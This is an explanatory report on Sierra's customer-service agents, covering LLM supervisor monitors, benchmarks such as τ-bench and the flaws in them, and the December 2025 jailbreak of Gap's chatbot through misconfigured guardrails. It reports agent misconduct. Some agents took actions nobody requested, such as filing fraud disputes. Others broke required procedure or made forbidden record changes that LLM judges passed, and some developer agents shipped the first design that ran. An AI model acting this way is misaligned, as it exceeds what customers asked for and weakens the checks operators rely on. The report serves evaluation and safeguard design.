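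Sierra's supervisors also check for different things. If one checks facts and another looks for medical advice, a false refund deadline may get only one relevant check, without the added protection of a second.

Sierra does use human judgment to calibrate its monitors, the LLMs that review conversations afterward. *Who monitors the monitors?* describes how several models grade sample conversations, and Sierra compares their verdicts with labels from its team and refines the definitions until the models agree consistently. The human labels are valuable because agreement among the models alone would be much weaker evidence. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find errors the models share.

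### The Gap incident

In December 2025 (the month given in Chai's *The Gap incident*), users got the clothing retailer Gap's chatbot to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra supplied the chatbot and apologized to Gap, according to The Information.

EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns* reports that Rachel Whetstone, Sierra's head of communications, blamed a "bad actor" who had been trying to jailbreak (bypass the restrictions on) the agents of more than a dozen Sierra clients. She said Sierra's abuse detection had stopped every attempt except the one on Gap's agent, which succeeded because that agent's guardrails had been "inadvertently misconfigured". Sierra then corrected the guardrails, and the chatbot stayed online. No public comment by Bavor on the incident was found.

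If Whetstone's account is right, the system did well on the other agents, but Sierra is the only source for that and didn't publish the number of attempts. Glean, an AI search company, had trouble similar to Gap's. The Information found that Glean's website chatbot would advise on how much vodka to buy for a party.

The "bad actor" is a weak excuse, however, because the design was meant to stop this kind of attack. Bavor had already listed manipulation by customers among the things supervisors check for in 2024, and Sierra puts sensitive topics in the level with the lowest tolerance for error.

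The arithmetic about supervisors doesn't cover this kind of failure. A supervisor that misses 10% of errors misses them scattered across all clients, but a wrong setting can disable a protection completely for one client, and every similar attempt may then succeed until somebody notices. Adding a second supervisor won't help if the same setting controls both. A company buying an agent should therefore ask how well the safeguards work and how the vendor verifies that they are switched on. Sending a few forbidden questions to every live agent after each change would be an easy way to check that they are on.

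According to Sierra, each release of an agent is a fixed snapshot of its code, prompts, model versions and documents, so a client can return to an earlier version immediately. That helps only if the earlier version was configured correctly and somebody has spotted the problem. Sierra also describes supervisors that look for sensitive situations in which an agent has too few guardrails. Whetstone is not reported as saying whether a supervisor was running on Gap's agent, or whether Sierra or Gap made the mistake in the settings.

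It has since become harder to say who configures the guardrails. In 2026 Sierra introduced Ghostwriter, an AI agent that builds other agents from a client's documents and plain-English instructions. Sierra's *Agents as a Service* promises "sophisticated guardrails built-in" and says Ghostwriter tests its changes and prepares them for review. Automation could prevent the mistakes a tired employee might make in a settings menu, but it could also repeat one bad default across many clients. The reviewer may be a customer-service manager who didn't write the guardrails and doesn't know if one is missing.

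## How reliable are these agents when they are tested?

A manager who can't spot a missing guardrail by reading an agent's settings may still find it by testing the agent. In June 2024 Sierra's researchers released τ-bench ("tool agent user benchmark"), a public test for such agents. Bavor used its first results to argue that an LLM needs a platform like Agent OS around it before it can serve customers.

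### How τ-bench works

Each task is a conversation between an LLM playing the customer and the AI agent being tested. The simulated customer follows instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing records in a mock database. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the retail store has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and seven of the agent's 13 tools can change a record.

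Suppose the simulated customer wants to cancel an airline ticket for a refund, but the policy doesn't allow it. The agent should look up the booking and refuse. When the conversation ends, ordinary code compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have left. In this case, the database should be unchanged. Some tasks also require the agent's replies to include certain information. The code doesn't grade how the agent reached the result, so it works even if the customer is grumpy, confused or clumsy with words.

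The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks. Bavor told Sequoia Capital that LLMs on their own did an "absolutely terrible job". The results support his view that LLMs alone weren't good enough, but they don't show how much Sierra's platform, Agent OS, adds, because he gave no score for an agent built on it.

### Eight successes in a row

An agent that handles a request correctly once may fail on the same request next time, so τ-bench also reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k separate attempts, averaged over tasks.

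To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The task's score is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. This score is the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain no failures. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, 15 of the 28 possible pairs consist of two successes, so for k = 2 the task scores 15/28, or about 54%. For k = 8 it scores zero, because the only possible set includes the two failures. The estimate of pass^k is the average score over all tasks.

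Bavor explained the measure with an incorrect calculation. He said that "0.61 to the eighth power is about 25 percent", but it is about 1.9%. The 25% figure is still close to what Sierra's researchers measured for GPT-4o over eight attempts at the retail tasks.

Multiplying 0.61 by itself assumes that the agent has a 61% chance on every task. Real tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose the agent always succeeds on a quarter of them and succeeds 48% of the time on the rest:

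- Average success: 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.48 = 61%
- All eight attempts: 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.48⁸ ≈ 25%

The split is hypothetical, but later results show the same pattern. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that on a newer banking test, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 37.4% of tasks at the first attempt and on 20.6% in all four attempts. Bavor's method would have predicted about 2% for all four.

If the agent's failures cluster in certain kinds of request, a company can look for the kinds it gets right every time, automate those, and send the others to staff. No part of the job would be safe to automate if every request carried the same 39% risk of failure.

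Bavor also called the measure "pass@k", which usually means the chance of at least one success in k tries. The two measures can give very different results. Toloka's *TAU manufacturing* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a pass^5 of 6% and a pass@5 of 60% on a manufacturing test based on τ-bench. A programmer can often discard four bad drafts and keep the fifth, but a customer whose refund went to the wrong account isn't helped by the fact that a later attempt would have worked.

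### Scores since 2024

τ²-bench, from June 2025, added a telecom company whose customers also have to do things, such as turning off airplane mode on a phone. Guiding somebody else proved harder than doing the work directly. GPT-4.1's success rate dropped by 18%, and that of another OpenAI model, o4-mini, by 25%, when the agent had to work through the customer instead of controlling every tool itself. (The paper thanks Bavor for his "unwavering support".)

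In March 2026 Sierra announced *τ³-Bench*, with versions for company documents and for voice. The document version is set at a bank with 698 documents, and an average task requires information from about 19 of them. Even when given exactly the documents it needed, the best model succeeded on only about 40% of tasks. Retrieval, which Bavor recommends for factual accuracy, therefore solves only part of the problem. Some models also took the correct actions and then added others that the customer hadn't requested, such as filing a fraud dispute in addition to ordering a replacement card.

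Voice matters because about 80% of customer-service inquiries come by phone, by Bavor's estimate. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks with background noise, varied accents, interruptions and dropped audio. If an agent misheard a name or email address, it couldn't verify the customer, and everything after that failed. Accents hurt performance the most overall, although they barely affected Google's model. The voice models tested date from December 2025 to February 2026. In May 2026, Barres wrote that voice agents had closed most of their gap with text models that don't reason at length before answering.

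| Tasks | Model | Success on one attempt | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61% | Sequoia Capital |
| Airline, 2024 | GPT-4o | 35% | Sequoia Capital |
| Telecom, June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | Barres and colleagues |
| Retail, airline and telecom in text, March 2026 | GPT-5 | 85% | Ray and colleagues |
| The same by voice, clean audio | xAI's voice agent | 51% | Ray and colleagues |
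| The same by voice, realistic audio | xAI's voice agent | 38% | Ray and colleagues |
| Banking, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | Sierra |
| Banking, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | Sierra |

The banking record has since risen again. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Its leaderboard is undated, so newer models may have passed that score. Leading models now routinely exceed 80% on the older text tasks, which makes Bavor's 2024 figures a poor guide to what an LLM can do.

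Sierra's newest test, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), covers building the agent, which is Ghostwriter's job. It gave AI developers a client, the client's business records and existing code to work from. The AI developers searched the records superficially, told the client almost nothing and shipped the first design that ran.

### Flaws in the benchmark

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the original airline tasks, compared with GPT-4o's 35%. It passes tasks where the agent should refuse the request, because the correct result is an unchanged database. It also gets the same result every time, so its pass^8 is 38% too. The do-nothing agent scores only 6% on the retail tasks, so Bavor's 61% figure for retail is more reliable than his airline figure.

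*τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from Princeton's HAL project, which compares AI agents, lists other known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

Sierra has addressed some of these problems. The designers of the telecom tasks checked that none counts as solved until every necessary fix is in place, which should stop a do-nothing agent from scoring. For τ³-bench, Sierra revised tasks in all three older domains, using an audit by Amazon and contributions from Anthropic and others. Its announcement doesn't mention the problem of do-nothing agents scoring. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks but finds that the ambiguous policy wording remains. Two tasks that depend on the same clause now have opposite answers, one allowing a workaround and the other refusing it.

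The simulated customers also make mistakes. When Barres and colleagues had people review the conversations, they found customer errors in 47% of airline, 40% of retail and 16% of telecom conversations. Most were harmless, but in about one in eight airline and retail conversations, the error made the task impossible for any agent.

Public tasks can also leak into the agents under test. Princeton HAL removed some results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in December 2025 because one agent's worked examples contained test questions. Keeping questions private helps prevent this, and Artificial Analysis did so with a business-workflow test it added to its main index in September 2026.

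### What a database check misses

An agent that tells a customer something false can still pass a test that checks only the database. The Air Canada chatbot misstated when Moffatt could claim a discount but changed no records, so such a test would have marked the conversation correct. τ-bench checks some replies for required information, but a reply can contain that information and still make a false promise.

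Other tests check for some of these failures. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, marks an agent down for stating a policy incorrectly. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for cases where the agent broke procedure in τ²-bench conversations that had earned a perfect score. In 11 instances, the agent did arithmetic in its reply instead of using the calculator tool its instructions required. One sum, $248 + $259 = $507, was correct, but a wrong total could also have passed if the final database was correct.

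A company could ask another LLM to read the transcripts and grade them. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested this on 2,160 airline and retail conversations from τ²-bench. The LLM judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. Two people then labeled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as canceling a reservation. The judge passed at least ten of the 11, even when it was given the policy. A stronger judge passed six without the policy. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

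A much simpler check, which used no LLM, caught all 11 by testing whether the agent had changed a record when the task called for no change. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the check used the benchmark's correct answers, and a company has no such answers for live conversations. But it can have them for simulated tests, since whoever writes a test can specify in advance whether the customer should get a refund.

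Im also tried checks that stepped in before the agent changed a record, much as Sierra's supervisors can, and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. The checks rejected valid requests because the summary they were given left out details such as the order's status.

### Testing a company's own agent

τ-bench compares models at invented companies. For a real client's agent, Bavor recommends a routine that starts before launch and continues for as long as the agent is in use.

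Sierra first has the agent talk to simulated customers. In their talk, Bavor and Fanelli described simulations with dozens of personas, simulated accounts and even simulated devices, including details such as whether an amber light is on. Bavor said Sierra runs tens or hundreds of thousands of these conversations before an agent first goes live. The client's own experts also try to make the agent fail. When developers change the agent, Sierra can replay hundreds or thousands of conversation snippets to check that nothing has got worse.

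Sierra's *Simulations* describes a third AI that judges whether the customer achieved the goal and the agent followed procedure. Sierra creates the test cases automatically from the client's procedures, help documents and past coaching. That saves a lot of work, but if a help page gives the wrong refund deadline, an agent that repeats the mistake may pass a test built from that page. A rule known only to a few long-serving employees won't be in the tests until somebody writes it down. Im's results are also a reason to check refunds and cancellations with ordinary code as well as an LLM judge.

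According to Sierra's *Release governance*, clients can require that an agent pass its simulations and that a named reviewer approve each change. Clients can then release the new version to a fraction of customers first. This exposes common faults early, but rare ones may take weeks to appear. If a fault occurs in one in 10,000 conversations and the new version handles 500 a day, the first case will take about 20 days to appear on average.

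After launch, staff review real conversations. Sierra biases the sample toward conversations likely to contain problems because, as Bavor put it, "There's no value in looking at a hundred great conversations." One client's team reviews a couple of hundred a day. A reviewer might note that the agent misread the warranty policy and explain the correct reading. Sierra then turns the correction into a new test, so it can rerun the conversation on every later version of the agent.

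The biased sample is a sensible way to find faults, but it can't measure how common they are. If reviewers find 20 errors in 200 suspicious conversations, the error rate across all conversations could be 5% or 0.05%. To estimate that rate, the client also needs to review a random sample, even if most of the conversations in it are good.

### One error in ten thousand

Sierra warns that one hallucination in ten thousand means one every day. That is right on average for an agent with about 10,000 conversations a day, though by chance about 37% of days would have none. Guardian Life's planned million dental calls a year come to about 2,700 a day, so the same rate would produce 100 hallucinations a year, or roughly two a week. Sierra doesn't say whether it is counting conversations or replies. If the rate applied to replies and each call had ten, Guardian would get about 1,000 hallucinations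 a year.

A client would have to check many conversations to show that an agent meets Sierra's goal of a bounded error rate. If it checks n randomly chosen conversations and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a bound of one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 conversations without an error. A team that reviewed 200 a day would need 150 days, and the agent would probably have changed several times by then. Simulations can produce that many conversations much faster, but they measure how the agent treats simulated customers rather than real ones.

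An agent with a low average error rate can also fail the same group of people every time. If one airline customer in 10,000 asks about bereavement fares and the agent always answers wrongly, its overall error rate is one in 10,000, but it misleads every bereaved customer who asks. So a client should set separate error limits for the topics where a mistake would do the most harm, even if few customers raise them.

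The figures Sierra does publish measure other things. In 2024 Bavor cited a client whose agent resolved more than 70% of inquiries, and satisfaction scores of about 4.5 out of 5. Human staff sometimes score lower, but he pointed out that they often get the hardest cases. Sierra has since reported resolution rates of "up to 90%" and satisfaction above 4.5 for clients that together run more than 35,000 tests a day. "Up to" describes the best results, so a typical client's rate may be much lower.

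A wrong answer that the customer believes, like the one Moffatt got, can improve both figures. In its posts on supervisors, simulations and releases, Sierra doesn't report how often its live agents make false statements or breach policy, or what limit it aims for. Sierra says its system reviews conversations afterward and logs defects automatically, so it probably has much of the data needed to publish such a rate.
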